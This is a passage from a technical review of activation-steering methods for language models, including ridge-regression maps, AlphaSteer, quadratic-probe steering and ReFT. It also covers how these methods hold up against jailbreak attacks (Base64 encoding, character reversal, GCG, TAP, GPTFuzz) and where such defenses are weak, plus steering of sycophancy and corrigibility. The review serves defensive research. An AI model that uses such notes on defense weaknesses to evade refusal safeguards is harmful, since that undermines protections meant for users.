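
$$W = S_{yx}(S_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - W\bar x$$

The inverse exists for any $\lambda > 0$, even with fewer pairs than dimensions, whereas the covariance-matching map needs more examples than dimensions.

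The two maps also scale the states differently. Suppose that a coordinate has variance 1 in both sets and that partners correlate at 0.8. Covariance matching keeps the coordinate's scale unchanged. Regression multiplies it by 0.8, even without a penalty, because it predicts only the part of $y$ that $x$ determines. The steered states then have a variance of 0.64, so they vary less than real target states.

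### What a heavy penalty does

Take one of the principal directions of $S_{xx}$, and let $s$ be the sum of the squared centred source values along it. The penalty multiplies the slopes that ordinary least squares would find for that direction by

$$\frac{s}{s + \lambda}$$

A conceptor shrinks a direction by a factor of the same form. At $\lambda = 1{,}500$, a direction with $s = 3{,}000$ keeps 67% of its slope, and one with $s = 100$ keeps 6%.

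The effect of $\lambda$ therefore depends on its size relative to $s$, which is the number of pairs times the variance. A direction with variance 1 keeps 6% of its slope with 100 pairs and 87% with 10,000. Doubling the scale of the hidden states multiplies $s$ by four, so the same $\lambda$ can shrink slopes a lot in one model and only slightly in another.

Herasymenko reports that when the penalty $\lambda$ is small, the model's output contradicts itself, stating that the Moon is made of rock and then correcting this to cheese. When $\lambda$ is above 1,500, the contradictions disappear and the output fluently defends the claim that the Moon is made of cheese. Herasymenko believes the heavy penalty filters out noise and leaves only the main semantic component.

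A heavier penalty can help by reducing the effect of noise in the target states. If that noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the unpenalised slope along a direction has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{s}$, or $\sigma/10$ when $s = 100$. A $\lambda$ of 1,500 reduces this to $\sigma/160$. When $s = 3{,}000$, the same penalty reduces the error only from about $\sigma/55$ to $\sigma/82$. The penalty therefore suppresses noise most along the directions where the training prompts vary least, and a new prompt may well vary much more along those directions.

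But the part of $W$ that survives the penalty may not represent the concept. The penalty shrinks $W$ least along the directions in which the source states vary most, and in a set of sentences about the Moon these probably reflect differences in wording. The change that all the pairs share, from another material to cheese, appears in the difference between $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, which goes into the unpenalised offset.

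To see what happens in the limit, write the map as

$$h' = \bar y + W(h - \bar x)$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $W$ shrinks to zero and the map sends every state to $\bar y$. A constant steering vector would instead preserve the differences between tokens.

The limit is a constant vector if the regression predicts the difference $y_i - x_i$ and adds its prediction to the state:

$$h' = h + (\bar y - \bar x) + (S_{yx} - S_{xx})(S_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}(h - \bar x)$$

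As $\lambda$ grows, the last term vanishes, leaving the difference in means at strength 1. The two versions differ only in whether the penalty pulls the matrix towards zero or towards the identity, so without a penalty they give the same map whenever $S_{xx}$ has an inverse.

For example, suppose that ordinary least squares finds a slope of 0.9 between a coordinate and its partner. The table shows the slope at $\lambda = 1{,}500$:

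| Sum of squares $s$ | Predicting the target state | Predicting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row covers directions in which the training states don't vary. A new prompt's state may have an important component in such a direction. A map fitted to predict the target removes that component, while a map fitted to predict the difference preserves it.

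In Herasymenko's description, the regression maps source states onto target states, and the result replaces the old state. Applied to a whole hidden state with a very large $\lambda$, this would make all tokens identical, and the model could not produce coherent text. Herasymenko reports coherent text, so either the sums of squares are well above 1,500, in which case the penalty isn't really heavy, or enough information passes through the neurons that the method leaves alone. Across the whole model, the method steered 2,568 neurons to switch language and 6,636 for the claim about the Moon. Gemma3-1B, the model in the Moon demonstration, has 26 layers with hidden states of 1,152 numbers. If a "neuron" is one of those numbers, the 6,636 make up about 22% of them.

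Either way, raising $\lambda$ reduces the matrix's effect on the result, so better text at a high $\lambda$ is poor evidence that the matrix helps. An easy test would be to compare steering the same neurons with the fitted map, with the target mean alone, and with the difference in means.

### The evidence from the Moon

The evidence is mainly sample outputs. When asked whether the Moon is made of cheese, the steered model answers with an enthusiastic yes. It then gives a history that starts with ancient Greek astronomers, who believed the Moon was a sphere, and ends with a vast layered cheese made of dark powder. The sentences are mostly grammatical, but the model describes its own explanation as "layered, layered" and barely develops it.

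A constant vector might have produced a similarly striking output. The question already mentions cheese, so the model only has to agree and elaborate. A moderate constant offset was enough in the earlier cheese example, and Scalena and colleagues switched the language of an answer by steering at constant strength. Herasymenko argues that constant vectors fail at such tasks but doesn't compare their outputs or scores with the matrix's.

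One commenter asked for several missing measurements, including the model's perplexity while it generated its made-up story and its score on basic tests of ability. The commenter also asked whether the model would still describe the inner planets as rocky, how it would describe the moons of Jupiter, whether it could discuss chalky cheeses or caves where people make cheese, and whether it would now claim that there are cows on the Moon.

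Herasymenko replied that perplexity "seems low" when the penalty is heavy, and that the model then rarely stutters. No figure accompanied this.

On precision, Herasymenko expected that the map "probably" wouldn't affect answers about Jupiter's moons unless the prompt led back to our own Moon. A question about mining on the Moon might bring up cheese mining, while the model should answer a question about cows from what it learned in training. These guesses are plausible but untested. Herasymenko didn't answer the question about basic abilities.

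If the guesses are right, the edit is narrow because the prompt pairs cover only a few of the concept's associations. Herasymenko says that covering all of them, including cows, caves and astrophysics, would take a huge dataset with separate pairs for each. Prompts that cover more than one or two associations at once spoil the result.

The commenter also noticed mistakes in the training sentences. One pair reads "The truth is that the Moon made of cheese" and "The fact is that the Moon made of metal." Both are missing "is" before "made", and they differ in "truth" and "fact" as well as in the material. Herasymenko said the grammatical errors were accidental, but that correcting them made the steering slightly worse, perhaps because the errors act as noise and stop the regression from fitting sentence structure. The mismatch between "truth" and "fact" also seemed to help a little.

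Nobody has tested that explanation. If most of the cheese sentences contained the word "truth" and most of the others contained "fact", the offset would include that difference too, and the model might be responding partly to a word associated with confident assertion.

### Protecting ordinary prompts

The commenter's questions are about what a fitted map does to inputs that it was never meant to change. We can add a requirement to the regression that it leave such inputs alone. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do this for refusal. They want a model to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past its safety training, while answering everything else as before. Their intervention is

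$$h' = h + \alpha \Delta h$$

where $\Delta$ is a matrix and $\alpha$ the steering strength. The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be zero on ordinary prompts and equal to a refusal vector $r$ on harmful ones. The vector $r$ is a difference in means between harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered.

Let the columns of $H_b$ be the hidden states of many ordinary prompts, recorded at the last token. The first requirement is

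$$\Delta H_b = 0$$

so every row of $\Delta$ must be at right angles to every ordinary state. The vectors with this property form the **null space** of $H_b$. To find it without handling a matrix with one column per prompt, Sheng and colleagues use the much smaller matrix $H_bH_b^{\top}$, which has the same null space. If $x^{\top}H_bH_b^{\top} = 0$, then

$$\lVert H_b^{\top}x\rVert^2 = x^{\top}H_bH_b^{\top}x = 0$$

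and so $x^{\top}H_b = 0$. The converse is immediate.

Let the columns of $U$ be the eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^{\top}$ with eigenvalue zero. The matrix $P = UU^{\top}$ projects onto the null space, so $PH_b = 0$. Any matrix of the form $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ meets the requirement, because $P$ maps an ordinary state to zero before $\tilde\Delta$ is applied.

The second requirement is a ridge regression on $n$ harmful states, the columns of $H_m$. It minimises

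$$\lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert_F^2$$

Every column of $R$ is the same vector $r$. With $^+$ for the pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one, the solution is

$$\tilde\Delta = RH_m^{\top}P\,(PH_mH_m^{\top}P + \lambda P)^{+}$$

Because the columns of $R$ are identical, $RH_m^{\top}$ equals $n\,r\,\bar h_m^{\top}$, where $\bar h_m$ is the average harmful state. The whole map therefore reduces to

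$$\Delta h = (a^{\top}h)\,r, \qquad a = n\,\bigl(P(H_mH_m^{\top} + \lambda I)P\bigr)^{+}\,\bar h_m$$

So despite its full-sized matrix, AlphaSteer adds a fixed direction $r$ with a strength that depends on the state. In effect, the regression trains a detector $a^{\top}h$ to output 1 on harmful prompts, under the constraint that it outputs 0 on ordinary ones. The null space restricts which states are steered, but not the direction of $r$. Unlike the gates with values between 0 and 1, the detector is unbounded, so a negative output would push a state away from refusal.

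For example, let the ordinary states be $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -2, 0)$ and the harmful ones $(2, 1, 2)$ and $(0, 1, 2)$. Only the third number is zero in every ordinary state, so $P$ keeps that number and deletes the rest. Without a penalty, $a = (0, 0, 0.5)$, which gives 1 for both harmful states and 0 for both ordinary ones. But the method can fail on other prompts. A harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject might have the state $(3, 1, 1)$, and it would get half of the push towards refusal. A well-disguised attack at $(2, 1, 0.4)$ would get only a fifth.

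*PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures the side effects of such interventions, describes the guarantee as no push on ordinary prompts whose states lie in the span of the training states.

With real data, that guarantee is only approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 ordinary prompts, which is more than the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state of the Llama model they tested, so the prompts may leave no exact null space. They therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. Ordinary states do vary a little in the corresponding directions, so steering still shifts them slightly.

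### How well the constraint works

The tests used seven kinds of jailbreak, none of which appeared in the training data, each applied to the same 100 harmful questions. Usefulness is the average of four scores: compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous, a comparison of answers with the unsteered model's, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of attacks that the model resisted and the second is usefulness:

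| Method | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49 / 67.1 | 21 / 77.6 | 25 / 63.8 |
| Constant vector $r$ | 100 / 29.1 | 100 / 19.7 | 99 / 2.4 |
| One decision per input (CAST) | 83 / 30.2 | 67 / 30.1 | 73 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 93 / 67.3 | 97 / 75.9 | 98 / 62.4 |

(The first numbers are averages of the scores for the separate attacks. For Llama, some of the printed averages don't match those scores.)

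AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as the constant vector and barely reduced usefulness. With the constant vector, Gemma was useless and answered no mathematics questions correctly. A weaker vector would have done less harm. But when Sheng and colleagues varied the strength, the constant vector and the other steering methods reduced usefulness as they blocked more attacks, while usefulness stayed roughly level with AlphaSteer.

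The constant vector's perfect scores also somewhat overstate how well it works. In one printed example, the attack hides a harmful request in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. With the constant vector applied, Llama replied with encoded gibberish. The constant vector scored 100% on that kind of attack, so the judge apparently counted gibberish as a successful defence.

CAST answered no mathematics problems correctly in any of the three models. Sheng and colleagues traced the failure in Llama to CAST's detector, which put most mathematics questions on the harmful side of the threshold. Any unfair advantage AlphaSteer got from the 900 mathematics problems in its training data was small. When the researchers removed them and fitted the map again, accuracy hardly changed in Llama and Gemma and fell by one to four points in Qwen.

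The amount of ordinary data matters much more. With 3,000 ordinary prompts, Llama's usefulness fell from 67.3 to 52.9, and with 1,000 it fell further while the model resisted nearly every attack. A thousand states can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so all the eigenvalues that the method treats as zero really are zero, and the training prompts are fully protected. But new ordinary prompts have components in directions that the training prompts didn't cover, and the detector can respond to those. The small sample therefore gave less protection than a large one on which the constraint was met only approximately.

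The share of eigenvalues treated as zero sets the trade-off directly. These are the results for Llama:

| Share treated as zero | Attacks resisted | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 67.4 |
| 30% | 92% | 67.3 |
| 60% | 93% | 67.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 63.4 |
| 99% | 99% | 42.1 |

With a small share, the detector can use only directions that ordinary prompts barely touch, and it misses more attacks, while a large share makes it react to ordinary prompts as well. The results are good over a wide middle range, so the setting doesn't need to be exact.

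Resistance to another attack, which disguises a request by reversing the order of its characters, was much more sensitive to the strength $\alpha$. Llama resisted 2% of these prompts at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at the default of 0.5. The detector presumably gives such prompts a low reading, which only a high strength can offset. A slightly better disguise might succeed at the default strength.

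Sheng and colleagues also tested the model against an attacker who has full access to the steering method and adjusts the prompt step by step to defeat it. With AlphaSteer, the model resisted 95.5% of the attacks after 200 steps, compared with 79.5% with the constant vector and 57.5% without steering.

Replacing the linear regression with a small neural network, a more flexible map, left resistance about the same, at 93%, but lowered Llama's usefulness from 67.3 to 56.1. Sheng and colleagues suspect overfitting. Performance fell most on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where compliance dropped from 91% to 64%.

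AlphaSteer is much better tested than Iterative Sparse Matrix Steering, but its results only show the benefit of varying how hard to push. Its matrix could also vary the direction, but it is fitted to push every harmful prompt along the same $r$. An ordinary probe trained on the same harmless and harmful prompts, used as a gate on the same vector, might do as well. CAST is also a gate, but it uses a different detector, so we can't tell from its failure on mathematics whether this probe would fail too. Giving each harmful prompt its own target in $R$ would test whether the direction should also vary, because the regression could then learn more than one direction.

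## Affine steering from a quadratic probe

*WAQS* ("weight absorption for quadratic probing and affine steering"; Zhu and Khalili, 2026) proposes a matrix that, unlike AlphaSteer's, varies the direction of the push as well as its strength. Zhu and Khalili train a probe to tell states with a property from states without it, then move each state along the gradient of the probe's score, which is the direction where the score rises fastest.

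A linear probe's score, $w^{\top}h + b$, has the gradient $w$ everywhere, so this recipe gives a constant vector. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic score instead:

$$s(h) = h^{\top}Qh + q^{\top}h + c$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix. The gradient is $2Qh + q$, so steering with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$h' = h + \alpha(2Qh + q) = (I + 2\alpha Q)h + \alpha q$$

This is an affine map with $W = I + 2\alpha Q$ and $b = \alpha q$.

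### What the extra terms can detect

Each entry of $Q$ is a weight on a product of two numbers in the hidden state. In the earlier example with two equal groups, the groups start at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and should end at (1, 3) and (11, −3). No linear score separates the starts from the targets, because the line segment between the two targets crosses the one between the two starts. The quadratic score $0.6\,h_2(5 - h_1)$ separates them, since it is 0 at both starts and 7.2 and 10.8 at the targets. Its gradient is (0, 3) at the first start and (0, −3) at the second, so steering at strength 1 leaves each group 1 unit from its target, compared with 3 units for the difference in means.

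In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) measured how much such products help a probe. In a synthetic test of whether two hidden yes-or-no values match, a linear probe was right 50.1% of the time and a quadratic probe was right every time. They also tested whether probes could detect that a subject and a verb agree in number, using 60 probe scores taken from the two words. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear probe scored a randomly chosen agreeing pair above a disagreeing one 76% of the time, and a full quadratic probe did so 87% of the time. A quadratic probe restricted to a single product of two linear scores did so 96% of the time. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so it was probably overfitting.

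Zhu and Khalili mostly use the same restriction, which they call rank 1:

$$s(h) = (u^{\top}h)(v^{\top}h) + q^{\top}h + c$$

For a state of 4,096 numbers this needs 12,289 parameters, whereas a full symmetric $Q$ alone has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

A probe that detects a property well may still steer badly. Lee and Kondor prefer polynomial probes because their scores don't depend on the choice of coordinates. If we double the scale of one coordinate and adjust the rest of the model to compensate, a refitted probe can give every input the same score as before. But the gradient step along that coordinate is then a quarter as large in the original units. Steering along the probe's gradient therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, unlike steering with the difference in means.

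### Why the score can't have a higher degree

Zhu and Khalili prove that a smooth score $s$ must be at most quadratic if the gradient steering map $T(h) = h + \alpha\nabla s(h)$ is affine for some $\alpha \neq 0$.

1. Then $\nabla s(h) = (T(h) - h)/\alpha$ is affine too. Write it as $Ah + a$.
2. The entries of $A$ are the second derivatives of $s$. Mixed second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation, so $A$ is symmetric.
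3. Let $r(h) = s(h) - \tfrac12 h^{\top}Ah - a^{\top}h$. Its gradient is $(Ah + a) - Ah - a = 0$ everywhere, so $r$ is a constant.
4. Hence $s(h) = \tfrac12 h^{\top}Ah + a^{\top}h + r$, which has degree two at most.

Conversely, any score of degree two or less has an affine gradient.

The map is affine only if we follow the raw gradient of the score $s$. If we followed the gradient of the probe's probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, each push would be multiplied by $p(1-p)$, and the map would no longer be affine. Rescaling every push to the same length or adding a gate also makes the map non-affine, so this method can't use the gates that helped constant vectors and rotations.

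Quadratic probes also don't produce every affine map. Since $Q$ is symmetric, so is $W$, which rules out maps such as 90-degree rotations of a plane and most LEACE projections.

### A pull towards one class and a push from the other

If both classes are Gaussian, the best possible probe is quadratic. Let the states with the property have mean $\mu_+$ and covariance $\Sigma_+$, and those without it $\mu_-$ and $\Sigma_-$. The best score is the log of the odds that $h$ belongs to the first class. Up to a constant, the log density of a Gaussian is $-\tfrac12(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and subtracting one class's log density from the other's gives

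$$\nabla s(h) = \Sigma_+^{-1}(\mu_+ - h) - \Sigma_-^{-1}(\mu_- - h)$$

The first term pulls the state towards the mean of the positive class, and the second pushes it away from the mean of the negative class. Each term is strongest along the directions where its class varies least. Collecting the terms gives $Q = -\tfrac12(\Sigma_+^{-1} - \Sigma_-^{-1})$ and $q = \Sigma_+^{-1}\mu_+ - \Sigma_-^{-1}\mu_-$.

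When both covariances equal $\Sigma$, the terms containing $h$ cancel and leave the constant vector $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, this vector is the difference in means.

When the covariances are unequal, the result differs from the transport map. In the earlier toxicity example, the toxic states had mean (0, 0) and covariance $\operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$, and the harmless ones had mean (3, 0) and covariance $I$. The gradient is then $(3 - 0.75h_1,\; 0)$. Steering at strength 1 moves (2, 0) to (3.5, 0) and (−2, 0) to (2.5, 0), whereas the transport map moved them to (4, 0) and (2, 0). The steered states have the same mean as the harmless ones but only half their spread along the first coordinate. A strength of 2/3 would match the spread but give a mean of 2 instead of 3 in that coordinate. A strength of 4/3 would give every state the same first coordinate, and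 higher strengths would reverse the states' order along it.

The result can be worse when the positive class has the larger variance. In a one-dimensional example, negative states have mean 0 and variance 1, and positive states have mean 3 and variance 4. The gradient is $0.75 + 0.75h$, which is negative below −1, so a state at −2 moves further from the positive mean. The probe correctly scores extreme values on either side as more typical of the positive class, but following its score moves about 16% of the negative states in the wrong direction. Zhu and Khalili illustrate the method with a drawing in which the pushes bend towards the interior of the positive cluster, which doesn't always happen.

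Estimating these covariances has the problems described earlier, so Zhu and Khalili's Gaussian version shrinks each one towards a multiple of the identity. Their other version trains the low-rank probe directly instead of computing it from the formula.

### Folding the map into the weights

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, noted that one can store a constant vector in a model's bias terms and then run the model as usual. An affine map allows the same trick with the weights. Suppose that a layer computes $h = Lx + \ell$ and we want to steer its output with $W$ and $b$:

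$$h' = W(Lx + \ell) + b = (WL)x + (W\ell + b)$$

So we replace $L$ by $WL$ and $\ell$ by $W\ell + b$. To steer the input of a layer instead, we replace $L$ by $LW$ and $\ell$ by $\ell + Lb$. If $Q$ is diagonal, the scale factors of a normalisation step can absorb the matrix too. (Llama models normally have no offsets in these places, so someone has to add them.)

The trick fails on the residual stream. A block reads the state $r$, computes $F(r)$ and adds the two. Steering the sum gives

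$$W(r + F(r)) + b = Wr + WF(r) + b$$

Multiplying the last matrix inside $F$ by $W$ and adding $b$ gives $r + WF(r) + b$. This lacks the term $(W - I)r$, because $r$ passes through a skip connection, which has no weights to edit. For a constant vector, $W = I$ and the missing term is zero, so constant vectors can be folded in anywhere.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* finds the same limit when starting from weight edits. Editing the weights that produce $F(r)$ leaves $r$ unchanged, whereas steering after the block applies the same matrix to both $r$ and $F(r)$. In a Llama model, the feed-forward outputs accounted for only 40–70% of the size of the block's output, so a map folded into the feed-forward part would not be applied to much of the state.

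Folding saves little time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhu and Khalili measured 2,637 generated tokens per second for both the original and folded versions, and 2,629 when adding a constant vector at run time. Applying a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would require more computation than adding a vector, but its 17 million multiplications per token are about 0.2% of what such a model already does. Folding's practical advantage is that ordinary serving software can run the edited model without extra code. But the steering then acts on every token, including those in the prompt, and nobody can switch it off for a single request.

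### Freezing the direction

A quadratic probe could beat a linear one because its direction adapts to each state, or because training happened to find a better constant direction. Zhu and Khalili separate the two with a control that other papers on state-dependent steering should copy. They keep the trained probe but evaluate its gradient only once, at the average training state $\bar h$:

$$d = 2Q\bar h + q$$

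They then add $\alpha d$ to every state. Because the gradient is affine, $d$ is exactly the average of the directions the adaptive map gives to the training states.

The test used TruthfulQA and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with a strength chosen separately for each method. GPT-4o judged whether each free answer was true and whether it was informative, and the combined score multiplies the two percentages. MC1 is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model ranks the best true answer above all the false ones, and MC2 is the share of probability that it gives to true answers. All figures are in per cent, with the reported spread for the combined score and MC1:

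| Method | Combined | True | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, adaptive | 20.43 ± 0.58 | 41.62 | 35.37 ± 1.84 | 55.43 |
| Quadratic probe, frozen | 13.47 ± 0.59 | 38.63 | 33.66 ± 1.50 | 51.05 |
| Linear probe | 13.28 ± 0.33 | 38.07 | 33.78 ± 1.33 | 51.06 |
| Difference in means | 18.82 ± 0.28 | 39.53 | 33.78 ± 1.33 | 51.12 |

When its direction was held constant, the quadratic probe did no better than the linear one. Training therefore hadn't produced a better constant direction, and the 7-point gain on the combined score came from letting the steering vary with the state.

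The difference in means closes about three quarters of that gap without any adaptation. This fits the results of Li and colleagues on the original LLaMA model, where the combined score was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% along a probe's direction and 42.3% along the difference in means, each at its best strength. So the frozen control shows that adaptation makes up for a mediocre direction, but adaptive steering beats a good constant direction by only 1.6 points. An obvious next experiment is to add the adaptive part, $2Q(h - \bar h)$, to the difference in means.

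Most of the gain comes from more informative answers. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers implies that about 49% of answers were informative with the adaptive map, 48% with the difference in means and 35% with the other two methods. The share of true answers differs by less than four percentage points across the four methods.

Zhu and Khalili say that the adaptive version and the frozen control apply the same steering on average, but this holds only for the training states, which come from the last token of each prompt. If the states during generation have a different mean, the adaptive map pushes them in a different average direction, and part of its gain may come from that difference. Makarov's work on CHaRS showed that the benefit of a better constant vector is easily mistaken for a benefit of adaptation. Freezing the direction at the average state of generated tokens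 would show whether that happened here.

### How much weight the truthfulness test can bear

The test steers a single attention head, the 18th in layer 14. Li and colleagues found it the best head for detecting truthfulness in the original LLaMA, but they steered 48 heads. They also observed that disturbing one head can hardly disrupt a model's fluency. A test on one head is therefore unlikely to reveal the damage that critics attribute to constant vectors.

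It may also be too weak to steer much. Zhu and Khalili give no scores for the unsteered model. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (2024) reports an MC1 of 33.5% and an MC2 of 50.6% for the unsteered chat version of this Llama model, almost the same as the constant vectors' scores. The chat version is probably the right comparison, because *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024) gives only 24.6% and 37.8% for the base model. If the setups are comparable, the constant vectors that the adaptive map beat barely affected the multiple-choice answers.

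The adaptive map leads by 1.6 points on MC1, but the reported intervals overlap too much for us to trust that lead. Zhu and Khalili also chose the strength for each method that gave the best MC1 score. The adaptive map's advantage looks clearest on the combined score, but the constant vectors might have scored better there at another strength.

The adaptive map's fluency is harder to judge because the two measures of it are hard to reconcile. Cross-entropy on ordinary text was 2.41 with the adaptive map, 2.13 with the linear probe and 2.17 with the difference in means. Zhu and Khalili call these values comparable, but the corresponding perplexities are 11.1, 8.4 and 8.8. The KL divergence from the unsteered model was only 0.005 to 0.006 for all three methods, and a model whose predictions change that little should predict text about as well as before. In the LLaMA experiments by Li and colleagues,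 by contrast, steering that raised cross-entropy by 0.25 gave a KL divergence of 0.27.

The results are more favourable for Gemma 3 12B, where the adaptive map had a combined score of 20.7, compared with 16.4 for the difference in means and 16.0 for the linear probe. The adaptive map also had slightly lower cross-entropy than either. The MC1 scores were again too uncertain to separate the methods (51.4 ± 5.3 for the adaptive map and 50.7 ± 2.9 for the difference in means). Zhu and Khalili report the frozen control only for Llama.

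### Refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility

For refusal, Zhu and Khalili attacked Llama 2 with three automated jailbreak methods. They chose strengths by how much each raised refusal of harmful requests, with limits on perplexity and on refusal of harmless ones. The first three columns give the success rate of the attacks, where lower is better, and the last two give accuracy on mathematics (GSM8K) and science questions (ARC-Challenge):

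| Method | GCG | TAP | GPTFuzz | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.4 | 49.6 |
| Linear probe | 10 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 49.2 |
| Difference in means | 10 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 22.6 | 49.0 |
| Angular Steering | 9 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 49.2 |
| Spherical Steering | 0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 19.5 | 47.4 |

Spherical Steering blocked every GCG attack, contrary to the paper's claim that all three attacks succeeded least often against the quadratic probe. It did worse than the probe on both sets of questions. The difference in means scored higher than the probe on mathematics, although the paper says that the probe matched or exceeded both constant vectors on every general benchmark.

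The remaining differences are small. The GPTFuzz rate ranged from 0.5 to 5 as the probe's rank varied from 1 to 16, as wide a range as across methods. The rank-1 quadratic probe was also slightly worse than the linear probe at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (88.9% against 92.9%), so these data show no sign that the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is curved.

The clearest advantage over constant vectors is on sycophancy. Following the design of Contrastive Activation Addition, Zhu and Khalili measured how far steering at layer 24 changed the probability of the target answer minus that of the alternative:

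| Method | Sycophancy, down | Sycophancy, up | Corrigibility, down | Corrigibility, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, low-rank | −0.078 | +0.032 | −0.036 | +0.382 |
| Quadratic, Gaussian | −0.056 | +0.033 | −0.036 | +0.405 |
| Linear probe | −0.036 | +0.005 | −0.032 | +0.370 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | −0.040 | +0.007 | −0.033 | +0.390 |

The low-rank probe was roughly twice as effective as constant vectors at reducing sycophancy and more than four times as effective at increasing it. The effects are still small, since a change of 0.078 in the difference moves only about 4 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other. Constant vectors already worked well for increasing corrigibility, and the methods' results lie within one another's reported spread.

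All the methods used the same four strengths, from 0.5 to 2, but the same $\alpha$ can produce a much longer push with one method than with another. The quadratic probes' results may therefore come from pushing harder. Reporting the average length of each push, or adding the frozen control, would show whether adaptation was responsible. If these tests steered the residual stream, as Contrastive Activation Addition does, the map couldn't have been folded into the weights.

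### Longer text

Zhu and Khalili don't test whether adaptive steering keeps a long text on topic or grammatical. TruthfulQA answers are usually a sentence or two, and the sycophancy and corrigibility tests use only the probabilities of two answer tokens. Cross-entropy on text the model didn't write doesn't measure errors that grow as the model reads its own steered output. Folding adds a risk because it steers the whole prompt. In the earlier comparison of token positions, steering the whole prompt made text break down at much lower strengths.

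The few printed samples, from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model steered towards including references and citations, are not encouraging. None of the steered excerpts contains a citation. In one prompt, Olivia earns \$9 an hour and works 4, 3 and 6 hours on three days, and the model is asked for her total pay. The unsteered model starts adding up the days correctly. Steered with the quadratic probe, it replies that the total can't be determined without her full name and the kind of work she does. Steering with the difference in means also makes the model ask about her work, and steering with the linear probe makes it use Monday's hours for Wednesday.

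## Constant vectors and affine maps trained by gradient descent

Researchers compute differences in means, covariance maps and ridge regressions from recorded hidden states, without using the steered model's output. With gradient descent, they can instead run the model with the intervention in place, compute the probability of the wanted text, and adjust the intervention to raise that probability.

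Affine maps trained this way often beat a difference-in-means vector by a wide margin. But the maps differ from that vector in three ways: they have a matrix, they were fitted to the model's outputs by gradient descent, and they usually have more trainable parameters. To find out whether the matrix itself helps, we need to compare the maps with constant vectors trained the same way.

### Training a low-rank affine map

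*ReFT* (2024), short for "representation finetuning", introduced the best-known trained map, LoReFT:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are orthonormal, so $RR^{\top} = I$, and multiplying both sides of the LoReFT update by $R$ gives $Rh' = Wh + b$. LoReFT therefore replaces the state's components along $r$ learned directions with values computed from the whole state, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. It is an affine map with matrix $I + R^{\top}(W - R)$ and offset $R^{\top}b$.

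At rank 1, with a single direction $u$, the map becomes

$$h' = h + (w^{\top}h + b - u^{\top}h)\,u$$

Only the strength varies from token to token here. The direction can vary only at rank 2 or higher.

For example, take the earlier states (4, 1) and (1, 3), whose second number tracks how positive the text is, and let $u = (0, 1)$:

| Learned values | First state | Second state | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
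| $w = u$, $b = 5$ | (4, 6) | (1, 8) | A constant vector |
| $w = 0$, $b = 5$ | (4, 5) | (1, 5) | Every token at the same level |
| $w = (1, 0)$, $b = 0$ | (4, 4) | (1, 1) | A level read from the rest of the state |

Training can produce any of these, or a mixture. It maximises the log-probability of the example answers while keeping the model's own weights fixed. LoReFT acts only on a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so it affects generated tokens only through attention. A simpler variant, DiReFT, uses $h + W_2^{\top}(W_1h + b)$ and does not constrain the rows.

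*ReFT* compares these maps with RED, an earlier method that it describes as applying one scale and one shift per coordinate, $h' = s \odot h + b$, at every layer and token. LinEAS learns a map of the same form by matching hidden states, whereas RED trains on output text.

When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to follow instructions, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 85.6% of the time with LoReFT and 81.7% with RED. Both methods used the same number of trained parameters, and halving LoReFT's number lowered its win rate only to 84.1%, so parameter count wasn't the main reason for its lead. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the two methods scored about the same (84.2 for LoReFT and 84.3 for RED in a small RoBERTa model, and 88.2 and 88.0 in a larger one). The methods also act on different tokens, so LoReFT's lead on instruction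 following may come from that difference rather than from the shape of the matrix.

The GLUE test also includes BitFit, which trains only the model's bias terms. Each bias term adds the same vector for every token, though BitFit trains these terms at many points inside each layer. In the small model, BitFit averaged 82.3, about two points below LoReFT. The whole gap comes from two of the eight tasks: CoLA, on whether sentences are grammatical (54.0 against 60.4), and RTE, on whether one text implies another (69.8 against 79.0). Both methods average 89.1 on the other six. The gap is uncertain, since the researchers replaced some random seeds on these same two tasks because the results were unstable. BitFit trained about five times as many parameters as LoReFT, an advantage that constant methods usually lack in these comparisons.

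### AxBench: two constant vectors, one of them trained

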